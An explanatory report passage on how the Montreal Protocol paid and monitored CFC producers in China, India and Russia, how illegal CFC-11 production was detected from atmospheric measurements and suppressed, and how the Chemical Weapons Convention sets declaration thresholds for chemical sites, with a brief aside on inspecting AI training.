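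Those margins were less secure than it had hoped. Electronics firms did without its solvents, Congress restricted HCFCs in 1990, and by 1996 hydrocarbons had taken 90 per cent of the German market for household refrigerators. But the large producers kept most of the refrigeration business. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the main losers were small CFC producers, especially those in developing countries, which could not compete in the new markets.

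## How the Montreal Protocol handled new producers

By 1997 China was the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Bank (2014). In 1981 the American trade association had put China's CFC output at zero. China's consumption of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12 per cent a year from 1986, more than tripling by 1997. By then its factories were making about 95,800 tonnes a year, mainly CFCs, halon and carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFCs that also destroys ozone.

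China had many plants, and on average they were small. A 2007 UNEP press release, republished by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau, reports that 31 factories had already stopped making CFCs or halons, and the World Bank reports that six more CFC plants closed that July. If all 37 were running in 1997, they averaged about 2,600 tonnes each. The 19 companies in the 1981 trade statistics averaged more than 33,000 tonnes each, though many ran several plants.

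India had four CFC producers by the end of the 1990s: SRF, Navin Fluorine, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast. Together they made at most 22,588 tonnes in 1999, according to ACHR News' *India to Get $82 Million to Phase Out CFCs*. That is about 17 times what the country's two producers made around 1981.

Russia had been making CFCs for decades, but its plants were missing from the Western statistics. The World Bank's *Russian Federation Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) lists seven producers, some of them research facilities, that could in theory make 143,200 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year. Their output peaked at 118,000 tonnes in 1990 and had fallen to about 12,500 by 1998, less than a tenth of capacity.

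The Bank estimated that the world produced about 160,000 tonnes of these substances in 1996, 68 per cent of it in Article 5 countries. By 1998 the estimate had fallen to 115,000 tonnes and the Article 5 share had risen to 78 per cent. Article 5 output therefore fell from about 109,000 tonnes to 90,000. In 1987 the companies covered by the trade statistics had made 807,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone. There were many new producers, but they replaced only a small part of what the old ones had stopped making.

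### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A company facing limits at home might have moved its factory to a country that had not joined the treaty and shipped the CFCs back. The negotiators wrote trade rules to make this unprofitable. From January 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption, so each tonne it sold them reduced the amount it could use at home by a tonne. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace this penalty with a ban on exporting CFCs to non-parties.

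The parties also agreed to list products that contain CFCs and to stop importing them from non-parties. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have filled refrigerators with CFCs in a non-party and exported the refrigerators. The list included refrigerators, air conditioners and most spray cans. For goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, the treaty required only a study of whether a ban was feasible. Customs officers can test the gas in a refrigerator, but a cleaned circuit board may show no sign of which solvent the factory used.

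The rules on technology were looser. McDonald explains that the treaty discouraged parties from transferring technology for making or using CFCs to non-parties, and from offering loans, subsidies or credits for CFC plants in those countries. Recycling equipment was exempt because it reduced the need for new CFCs.

A CFC maker that moved to a non-party could have sold its CFCs only there and in other non-parties, and its customers could not have exported refrigerators containing those CFCs to any party. This market shrank each time another country joined. McDonald counted 41 signatories in October 1989, and DeSombre counted 170 parties ten years later. The trade bans also gave countries that exported such goods a reason to join.

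However, the trade bans did not restrict factories in countries that had joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and most of the growth in their output was legal under the treaty.

### Later deadlines for developing countries

The treaty let a developing country delay each limit by up to ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of controlled substances per person a year. The country had to stay below that level during the delay, but the level still allowed a populous country to consume a lot. China had more than 1.1 billion people in 1990, so it could have consumed over 330,000 tonnes a year, close to the 372,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the EEC made in 1986. China actually consumed about 70 grams per person in 1997. India consumed no more than 20 grams per person between 1995 and 1997, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*.

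Even these terms did not persuade China and India to join at first. DeSombre notes that developing countries had not been the main cause of the damage and gave protecting the atmosphere a fairly low priority. The 1987 treaty called for richer countries to help with subsidies, aid and credits, but it set up no fund. McDonald found in 1989 that many developing countries were waiting for concrete help before joining.

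Access to substitutes was another concern. *A case of myopia?*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, described production of the refrigerant HFC-134a as a monopoly of DuPont, ICI and Elf Atochem. India would have had to give up chemicals that its own firms made and buy replacements from the companies that had sold most of the world's CFCs. SRF and Navin Fluorine helped pay for an institute in Hyderabad that was trying to develop an Indian process for making HFC-134a.

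China and India could hold out because their consumption was likely to grow, and without them the cuts in rich countries might eventually have achieved little. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined the protocol within two years.

The first limit on CFCs for Article 5 countries was a freeze from July 1999, followed by a 50 per cent cut in 2005, an 85 per cent cut in 2007 and an end to production and consumption in 2010. For most of these countries, the freeze held consumption at its average level for 1995 to 1997. The parties set this baseline before those years, so a country that consumed more in them would have a higher limit later. China's consumption grew quickly in that period, but it had grown at about the same rate since 1986, so its growth is weak evidence that anyone was trying to raise the baseline.

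In 2000, DeSombre was still unsure whether large developing countries would phase out these chemicals at all. She thought the risk that they wouldn't was more serious than the black market in CFCs, and that it resulted directly from the terms that had persuaded those countries to join.

### How the Multilateral Fund paid for closures

Seven developing and seven developed countries run the Fund through its Executive Committee, as the Indian government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The parties allocated the Fund $540 million for 1997–99. The World Bank and three other agencies prepare and carry out its projects. According to DeSombre, the committee showed early on that it would not approve whatever the agencies proposed. At its third meeting it rejected all of their work programmes as confusing and overlapping, and it later let the Fund's staff return weak proposals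 before the committee saw them.

At first the Fund mostly paid individual companies to stop using CFCs. The World Bank found this slow and costly in China, and the approach gave the government no control over the national total. If one refrigerator factory switched to a substitute, the CFC plants could sell to another factory instead. From 1997 the Bank and China worked on whole sectors, starting with halons and later including CFC production.

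In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay $150 million for China to close all its CFC plants over ten years, according to the environmental news service edie. China's CFC output had peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998, according to a UNEP press release republished by Global Policy Forum. The payment came to about $2,700 per tonne of peak annual output.

The agreement set a falling limit on national production, which the government divided among the plants as quotas. The World Bank's programme held a bidding round each year to decide which companies would be paid for making the cuts. Each company stated how much it would phase out and itemised its costs, and those asking the least per kilogram won contracts.

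Suppose China needed to cut 3,000 tonnes in one year. One plant offers to give up 2,000 tonnes for $4 million, another offers 1,000 tonnes for $2.5 million, and a third offers 1,000 tonnes for $5 million. Their prices are $2, $2.50 and $5 per kilogram. The first two bids win, and the cut costs $6.5 million. The third plant stays open for now, but the limit will keep falling, so it may have to accept less later. Such bidding tends to close the least profitable plants first and leave production in fewer hands.

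Funding depended on reductions, which inspectors checked. The programme also required certified dismantling of old equipment, since an idle plant could easily restart. Under UNEP's text of a later agreement on the use of HCFCs in China, the Fund releases instalments only after the government confirms that it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas that can keep the country within its limits.

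China banned most CFC production from 1 July 2007, two and a half years before its deadline. The order gave companies until 15 August to demolish their equipment (Reuters, *China moves to outlaw CFCs*, 2007), but it exempted CFCs used as raw materials and in medical sprays. The World Bank counts six plants that closed that July, while the UNEP release counts five and puts remaining output at about 550 tonnes a year. The counts probably differ because one plant stayed open to supply the exempted uses. Some companies later made CFC-11 illegally, but the declared industry had closed.

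### India's agreement and its price

Indian CFC producers had complained that the government expected them to stop production and find alternatives but arranged aid only for companies that used CFCs, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported in 1998. India asked the Fund for $250 million to close the CFC plants. The World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million, and after about four years of debate, the Executive Committee approved $82 million in November 1999, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). In return, India accepted annual production limits that would fall to zero by 2010.

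These prices are hard to compare because they depend on which year's production the payment is divided by. The figures below are approximate.

| | Payment | Production in the chosen year | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $150 million | 55,000 t (1998) | 2,700 |
| India | $82 million | 22,588 t (1999 limit) | 3,600 |
| Russia | $27.5 million (planned) | 44,865 t (1995) | 600 |
| Russia | $27.5 million (planned) | 12,464 t (1998) | 2,200 |

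Russia's price was far below China's when measured against its 1995 production, but much closer when measured against its 1998 production, because its plants lost most of their sales in those three years. India's higher price may reflect better bargaining or higher costs, but the total alone is not enough to tell which. The Chinese and Indian producers could also keep selling CFCs for up to ten years after the agreements, whereas Russia promised to close its plants within two.

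### Russia's plants

Russia was not an Article 5 country, so it could not use the Multilateral Fund. Like other industrialised countries, it was supposed to have stopped making CFCs by 1996, but it had told the parties that it would need until 2000. Ten governments, including the United States, Japan and Germany, agreed to pay for closing Russia's CFC plants together with the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects in poorer countries and the former communist states. The World Bank called this programme its Special Initiative.

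The Russian government had given each plant an annual quota since 1996. These quotas totalled 53,930 tonnes in 1996, when the plants made only 18,150 tonnes. By 1998 the quotas had fallen to 12,070 tonnes, about the same as output. The collapse in demand had therefore caused most of the fall in production before the quotas were low enough to limit it.

For 1999, the government allowed producers to make 6,998 tonnes of CFCs for domestic use and another 10,430 tonnes to store and sell after the plants closed. The total exceeded their 1998 output, so production could have risen just before the closures. Owners of existing refrigerators would still need CFCs for repairs, and the Bank worried about cutting off their supply while few repair businesses could recover and reuse old refrigerant.

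Under the plan, producers would receive 30 per cent of their compensation once all of them had signed agreements, and the other 70 per cent after independent inspectors had verified that every plant had permanently closed. Each company's payment therefore depended partly on the others, which gave them all a reason to object if one held out. This was practical with seven companies but would have been much riskier with dozens, because one company's failure could have delayed payment to the others.

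Even very small operations had to take part. Russia's National Pollution Abatement Facility prepared an environmental assessment for ending CFC-13 production at a pilot plant in Redkino, although the whole country had made only 12 tonnes in 1998. The final grant was $26.2 million, including $8.5 million from the GEF, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. The companies received their money after the plants were confirmed closed, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

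### Did the payments encourage companies to build plants?

Paying companies to close CFC plants may tempt them to build new ones, or to keep unprofitable ones open until the money arrives. The Fund's main safeguard was that it would not pay to convert factories built or expanded after July 1995. National production limits also helped, because a new plant would have had to take quota from existing ones.

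The GEF project in Russia applied a similar rule to companies that used CFCs. A dry-cleaning business called Diana increased its use of CFC-113 from 14 tonnes in 1997 to 80 in 1998. The World Bank refused to consider it for a grant because it was a new user, and expected the company to run short of CFCs after 2000. For companies that qualified, past use of the chemicals determined the maximum grant.

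Owners of older plants could still do well under these rules. *A case of myopia?* described the $82 million for India as a windfall for its CFC producers. They could keep selling CFCs while the limits fell, probably at higher prices. But India received less than a third of what it had asked for, and the producers had to shut down a legal business.

The objection is stronger for HCFCs. When the parties brought forward the HCFC deadlines in 2007, they told the Fund to revise its rule on factories built after 1995. In 2013 the Fund agreed to help China retire unused HCFC capacity as well as operating plants, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). The first five production lines to close had made 58,864 tonnes a year and had the capacity to make 88,000, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on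 International Ozone Day* (2014).

Companies may have built this spare capacity simply because they expected sales to keep growing. Paying to remove it also makes sense, because if only the lines in use closed, owners could start up the idle ones and sell to the same customers. But a company that expects to be paid for unused equipment has less reason to avoid overbuilding, so an early cut-off date matters more when payments cover capacity as well as output.

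### HCFC and HFC producers today

The 2013 agreement offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production for controlled uses by 2030, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. The first $95 million depended on verified annual reductions. Article 5 countries had to cut HCFCs by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025. They must eliminate them from 2030, except for a small allowance for servicing existing equipment until 2040.

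Some HCFC plants will outlast these deadlines. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) explains that the Protocol does not limit HCFC-22 used as feedstock, which factories turn into other chemicals. The same plant can make HCFC-22 for air conditioners, which counts towards the limit, or for plastics factories, which does not. China therefore had to ensure that plants which took the Fund's money would not switch to feedstock. Other plants face no such restriction, so the authorities still have to track where their HCFC-22 goes.

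HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries are reducing production and consumption of HFCs in stages rather than ending them completely. The amendment again gives developing countries later deadlines and access to the Fund, and it will ban trade in HFCs with countries outside it from 2033. It also requires parties to destroy, as far as practicable, the HFC-23 that forms as a by-product in HCFC-22 plants. The parties are still working on this problem, and TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report from their technical advisers, is devoted to HFC-23 emissions.

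The Fund's costs have grown with the list of chemicals. Estimates of what it will need for 2027–29 range from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to UNEP's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). That is two to three times the allocation for 1997–99, before adjusting for inflation.

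## Illegal CFC production and how it was detected

The Multilateral Fund could pay a factory to close only if the government knew the factory existed. In the 1990s smugglers took CFCs into countries that were phasing them out, and in the 2010s hidden factories in China made CFC-11 after the worldwide ban. Customs officers caught some of the smugglers, but scientists measuring the air at remote sites revealed how much CFC-11 was being made.

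### Smuggling in the 1990s

Smugglers could buy CFCs from factories that made them legally, either in developing countries or in rich countries, where production was still allowed for export and essential uses. DeSombre reports that some investigators traced much of the black market to Russian plants. A customs officer who found a cylinder of CFC-12 had no proof of a crime, because the same gas could be legal or illegal depending on its destination and how it was described in the paperwork.

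Recycled CFCs remained legal to use and are hard to tell from new ones, so smugglers relabelled new CFCs as recycled. Some countries exported "recycled" CFCs although they had no means of recycling them. Other smugglers avoided the American tax, which was almost $12,000 per tonne of CFC-12 in 1995, by declaring that a shipment was only passing through the United States and then selling it there. Smugglers also drove CFCs into the United States from Mexico, where they were cheap to make, and from Canada, where taxes were low.

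The main buyers of smuggled CFCs were garages that refilled car air conditioners. Converting a car to a substitute cost $200 to $800, so these garages could undercut their competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. Large industrial users mostly avoided smuggled gas because it was often impure and they did not want trouble with the tax authorities.

Estimates of the scale of the illegal CFC trade are poor. Industry sources suggested that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market, and in some American ports only narcotics smuggling was worth more. But companies selling substitutes had a reason to stress the problem because they were losing customers to smugglers, and the port rankings depend on how hard customs officers look. DeSombre calls the extent of the trade unknown. She expected it to shrink as owners scrapped their old cars.

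In 1997 the parties agreed to an amendment requiring licences for imports and exports of CFCs, including used and recycled ones. If one government has licensed exports of 100 tonnes to a neighbour and the neighbour has licensed imports of only 60, officials know to look for the other 40. Only 24 states had ratified the amendment by September 1999. Licensing also does not help against a factory whose owner never applies for a licence.

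### The slowdown in the air

By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for uses that would release it. About 1.4 million tonnes remained in older products in 2008, mostly in insulating foam, and scientists call this stock the bank. As the bank leaked away, emissions should have fallen and the amount in the air should have dropped faster each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, report that it did not. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year. By 2015–17 it was falling by only 1.0 ± 0.2. (The ranges here are one standard deviation, so the true value has roughly a one-in-three chance of lying outside them.)

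To calculate emissions from concentrations, scientists need to know how fast the gas breaks down. Suppose the atmosphere holds about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and a molecule lasts 57.5 years on average, as Montzka and colleagues assumed. Then about 96,000 tonnes break down each year. The total falls by 42,000 tonnes a year if emissions are 54,000 tonnes, but by only 29,000 if emissions rise to 67,000. The decline also slowed because the stock was shrinking, which left less CFC-11 to break down each year.

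Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–12 and 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–16. Annual emissions rose by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

A change in the winds could have produced part of the same pattern, because CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere and less of it breaks down when less air circulates there. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models driven by recorded weather. They concluded that the simple model might have overstated the increase by as much as half. But when they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one. The gap between the two hemispheres also did not widen in those simulations, whereas the measured gap had grown by 50 per cent. Most CFC-11 comes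 from the north and takes time to mix southwards, so new northern emissions would widen the gap.

Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the new CFC-11 emissions came from eastern Asia. In the autumns after 2012, samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Those two had risen and fallen together since at least 2009, but CFC-11 did not rise and fall with them until after 2012.

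Leaks from old products could explain the figures only if the share of their remaining CFC-11 that escaped each year had doubled in 15 years. If the demolition of old buildings were the cause, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident while producing HCFC-22, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amount to be small and the factories to capture most of it. They concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

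The same measurements provide little evidence about the earlier smuggling. Reported production and leakage explain the CFC-11 record from 1995 to 2002 reasonably well, as expected if smugglers mostly moved gas that factories had reported producing.

### Tracing it to eastern China

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which region the gas came from. Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the air often arrives from China. CFC-11 readings at these stations stay near a background level and jump when polluted air passes over. Scientists use a weather model to trace where that air has been. With thousands of readings, they can look for the map of emissions that would best reproduce the jumps.

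According to the geoscience magazine Eos, results published in 2019 showed that eastern China had emitted an extra 7,000 tonnes of CFCs a year since about 2013, particularly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Separate air samples from Taiwan also gave an increase of 7,000 tonnes for China, but with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes, so they add only modest support.

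The origin of the rest is unknown. The two stations were poorly placed to detect emissions from western China, and few or no instruments covered much of Africa, South America and the rest of Asia.

### What investigators found in the foam industry

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese companies that made insulating foam or its ingredients. Its investigators bought chemical samples online and had them tested. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in foam. Traders said that most of the industry used it because it was cheaper and worked better. Some companies made the gas themselves, and others bought it from factories whose location they would not reveal. The gas was also easy to export once it was mixed into the liquid ingredients for foam.

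Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports EIA's explanation for why foam makers returned to a CFC they had given up. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012. In 2013 it began to restrict HCFC-141b, the legal blowing agent that many of them used, and the price of HCFC-141b rose. If EIA is right, phasing out HCFC-141b, which also depletes ozone, helped bring the CFC back into use.

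EIA estimated that Chinese foam makers released between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017, enough to explain most of the global increase. This estimate is the weakest part of EIA's case, because EIA scaled up what a few companies said about themselves, and those companies were not a random sample. It is higher than the increase Rigby's team found, but that team could measure only eastern China. The evidence that illegal use occurred is much stronger, since laboratory tests, traders' accounts and air measurements all support it.

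### China's response and the fall in emissions

EIA handed out its findings at a meeting of the parties' working group in July 2018. Yang, who was there, says China's delegation condemned EIA for "baseless accusations" drawn from social media. The delegation said inspectors had followed up on 19 companies EIA had named and found no evidence against nine; the other ten cases were still open. According to Dialogue Earth, a Chinese embassy spokesperson later acknowledged in a letter to the Guardian that one foam maker had used CFC-11 and that inspectors had found two illegal factories making it. By November the government was describing its own monitoring of these chemicals as "extremely weak".

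Chinese authorities had been finding illegal producers for years. China Daily gives an official count of 24 cases of illegal manufacture of ozone-depleting substances from 2010 to mid-2018, along with 44 of illegal use and five of illegal sale. Fourteen of these cases involved CFC-11. Officials destroyed 84 tonnes of it but evidently did not realize how much more there was.

China's own account of the crackdown, published as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes three hidden plants:

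| Site | Raw material found | CFC-11 found |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a seafood workshop, Liaoning, July 2018 | 145 t | none listed |
| Idle machinery works, Henan, July 2018 | 32.6 t | 29.9 t |
| Idle resin workshop, Henan, May 2019 | about 70 t | 13 t |

Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.1 tonnes of the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, so the combined stocks at the three sites would have yielded at most about 225 tonnes. This is less than 4 per cent of the extra CFC-11 that eastern China was releasing every year. Inspectors find only what is on site on the day of a raid, and each plant may have made far more over its lifetime, but the gap is large enough to suggest that inspectors missed most of the producers or arrived after they had stopped.

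Inspectors also visited 1,172 businesses in the autumn of 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11. The following summer they visited 656 businesses and tested products from 322. Portable detectors flagged samples from 37 of the 322, and laboratories then had to check those samples.

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Stations in South Korea and Japan again provided the regional data, which put eastern China's emissions at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year by 2019, 10,000 ± 3,000 less than in 2014–17. That decline accounts for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall, so other places probably cut their emissions too. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other industrial gases. These changes came before the coronavirus pandemic slowed the Chinese economy.

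Yang credits the inspections and prosecutions for the decline, but the timing makes it hard to say how much they contributed. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can escape from plants making CFC-11, began to fall one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests production was already dropping in 2017 or 2018, and Montzka and colleagues did not publish their findings until May 2018. Earlier local enforcement or a change in prices may have started the decline. The publicity and the national campaign could then have kept production from recovering.

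### Why the method worked, and what it missed

CFC-11 is unusually easy to monitor from a distance. It lasts for about 50 years, long enough to spread around the world, so two independent scientific networks can track the global total from just 13 sites. It has no natural source that could be confused with factory emissions. Scientists can also measure it without a government's declaration or permission to enter a site. Inspectors of AI training would lack this advantage because training leaves no gas in the air.

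But the first warning, from Montzka and colleagues, came five years after emissions began to rise in about 2013. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was small compared with the 54,000 tonnes already being released annually, and it took several years of data to distinguish new production from the effects of unusual winds. A smaller operation might have gone undetected because the amount leaking from old foam is uncertain.

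The first warning also did not show where the gas came from. The Conversation (2019) notes that the episode exposed shortcomings in the networks for detecting regional emissions. Even good stations cannot locate a single plant from hundreds of kilometres away. "The further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes," Rigby told Eos. People had to search locally to find the workshop in Liaoning.

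Production is harder still to estimate, because most of the CFC-11 used in insulation stays in it for decades. If a quarter escapes during manufacture, 10,000 tonnes of extra emissions would imply production of 40,000 tonnes. Depending on the losses assumed, plausible estimates of unreported production in 2013–18 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. EIA estimates 40,000 to 70,000. By 2020 illegal production had probably added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of CFC-11, and much of this will eventually leak out. The damage to the ozone layer should still be small if production has stayed low.

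Governments have begun to fill the gaps in monitoring. China planned to start building its own stations in 2021 and to take measurements from 2022. According to Yang, one party said it was alarming that outsiders to the Protocol had caught the violation. In 2024 the parties approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations.

### Emissions that the treaty permits

Several less common CFCs, including CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115, also became more abundant between 2010 and 2020. These three can be raw materials or by-products in making HFCs. The Protocol exempts feedstock on the assumption that little will escape. EIA (2023) argues that a lot escapes, and puts avoidable greenhouse gas emissions from the production of fluorine chemicals at up to 492 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That is a campaign group's upper estimate, and some of the gases could come from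 illegal production instead.

Exempt production makes it hard to tell legal chemicals from illegal ones, a problem customs officers also had with smuggled CFCs. When almost nobody could legally make CFC-11, a rise in its atmospheric concentration was strong evidence of a violation. But if factories may lawfully make a chemical as an intermediate, a rise could come from a leak, a by-product or illegal production, and atmospheric measurements alone are not enough to determine which.

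The newest disputes involve such mixed cases. According to Yang, scientists have detected unexpected emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, since 2022, and methyl bromide rose in 2023 and 2024. Both have again drawn attention to China. In 2024 the United States and China submitted competing drafts of a decision on HFC-23 before the parties agreed on a text. An earlier attempt to deal with the gas backfired badly because a UN climate scheme gave companies carbon credits for burning it, and some deliberately made more so that they could be paid to destroy it.

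### Small producers after the large ones left

The hidden plants show that making CFC-11 never required a company like DuPont. Two sets of production equipment fit behind a seafood workshop. Few companies had made CFCs because large plants were cheaper to run and had ready customers. Neither advantage prevented someone from setting up a small plant once the large ones had closed and legal alternatives had become expensive.

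Nobody knows how many people did so. The Chinese CFC plants that closed with the Fund's help had averaged about 2,600 tonnes a year. Producing 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes would have taken about 10 to 40 plants of that size, and the illegal plants were probably smaller and more numerous. Yang infers from the three small sites found in the crackdown that there was no widespread return to CFC production. That is hard to reconcile with the tonnages, unless a few large, unreported plants made most of the gas.

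Yang's explanation of why regulators missed the illegal production is more persuasive. The government was watching the roughly 50 companies that legally made ozone-depleting substances in China, which had quotas and were inspected frequently. But the new producers emerged among the users of CFC-11 in the foam industry, which consisted of many small and medium-sized firms that were costly to inspect. Officials had to test the blended ingredients to find any CFC-11 in them, and inspectors had no procedures or equipment to do this because nobody expected CFC-11 to return.

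China responded partly by moving its controls further up the supply chain. An illegal CFC-11 maker can hide in a village, but it still needs carbon tetrachloride as a raw material. Only 16 companies produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, and from June 2019 the environment ministry stationed supervisors at all of them in two-week shifts and required automatic meters on their output. Ten HCFC-22 producers also set up a hotline that paid informers between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. This was in the producers' interest because illegal CFC-11 competed with legal products. China has since added reporting duties covering these chemicals from production to disposal, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*.

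Even by the high estimate of 100,000 tonnes a year, the new producers made only about an eighth as much as the companies in the trade statistics made in 1987. CFC-11 could still be made after the large producers left the market, but by then most of the industries that had once bought CFCs no longer wanted them. Refrigerator and car makers had already redesigned their products, so the illegal plants sold mainly to foam makers.

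## Which chemical sites must be declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Montreal Protocol could aim to end CFC production because refrigerators, foams and sprays can all work without CFCs. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not aim to end production of every chemical that a weapons programme would use, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make polyurethane foam. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint pen ink and can also be made into mustard gas.

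A cap on production would not have helped much either. Each tonne of CFC-12 does about the same damage, so halving production roughly halves the harm, but the harm from phosgene depends on whether somebody diverts a small part of the supply to weapons. OPCW (2025) put international shipments of the most widely traded group of listed chemicals at about 569,000 tonnes in 2023. That is almost eight times the weight of all declared chemical weapons, and it excludes chemicals that were not exported. Halving this trade would have hurt the plastics industry and still left more than enough chemicals for an arsenal.

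### Purpose rather than quantity

The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes.

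The wording about types and quantities gives inspectors something to check, since they cannot observe intentions. A company that holds five tonnes of thiodiglycol and uses about that much each year to make ink has an obvious reason for its stock, while a government laboratory that holds 500 tonnes and makes no ink has no obvious reason to keep that much.

Because the criterion does not depend on a list, it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But it does not specify which chemical plants must be declared, so the negotiators wrote three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and added a broad category for much of the remaining organic chemical industry.

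### The four categories

According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), Schedule 1 covers chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals could help make weapons but have some legitimate uses, and companies do not produce them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have major legitimate uses, and companies produce them in bulk. Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) make organic chemicals that are on none of the schedules.

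The treaty's Verification Annex sets an amount above which a site must be declared and, for most categories, a higher amount above which inspectors may visit. The thresholds below are annual amounts per site for one example in each category.

| Category | Example | Civilian use | Declared above | Open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nitrogen mustard (HN2) | Cancer treatment | 100 g made, for a research or medical laboratory | Every declared site |
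| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Ink and dyes | 1 tonne made, processed or consumed | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes made | 200 tonnes made |
| OCPF | Urea | Fertiliser | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals made | 200 tonnes made |

Some chemicals have lower thresholds. For the few Schedule 2 chemicals toxic enough to serve as weapons themselves, the threshold is 1 kg or 100 kg, depending on the chemical. An OCPF must also be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a single unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, since these elements are common in nerve and blister agents. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, which excludes much of oil refining.

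Schedule 2 is unusual because it covers users as well as producers. An ink factory that buys two tonnes of thiodiglycol must report it, but a plastics factory that buys 2,000 tonnes of phosgene does not have to report as a Schedule 3 site. Covering users is practical for Schedule 2 because relatively few industrial sites use its chemicals. Tracking every buyer of Schedule 3 chemicals would have been as impractical as tracking every user of CFCs.

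Only Schedule 1 chemicals have a quantity limit. A party may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined for permitted purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must give notice before transferring any of these chemicals to another party, and both governments must report the transfer. Seventeen parties declared 29 such transfers in 2023.

The reporting duties become lighter down the table. A Schedule 1 facility reports how much of each chemical it made, how it used the chemical, and what it expects to make next year. A Schedule 2 site reports quantities and purposes for each listed chemical. An OCPF reports its name, address and main activities, roughly how many relevant plants it has, and which of a few broad ranges its output falls into, but it doesn't have to name every chemical it makes.

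### How many sites there are, and where

At the end of 2024, parties had declared about 5,500 sites. OPCW's counts show how few of them handle the most dangerous chemicals.

| Category | Declarable sites | Open to inspection | Parties with declarable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 37 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 35 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 |
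| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 80 |

Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) make up 84 per cent of declared sites, and Schedule 1 facilities make up 0.5 per cent. Half of the Schedule 2 sites report every year but are too small for routine inspection. Most of the thousands of sites the Convention covers are fertiliser, solvent and plastics plants that file a short form once a year.

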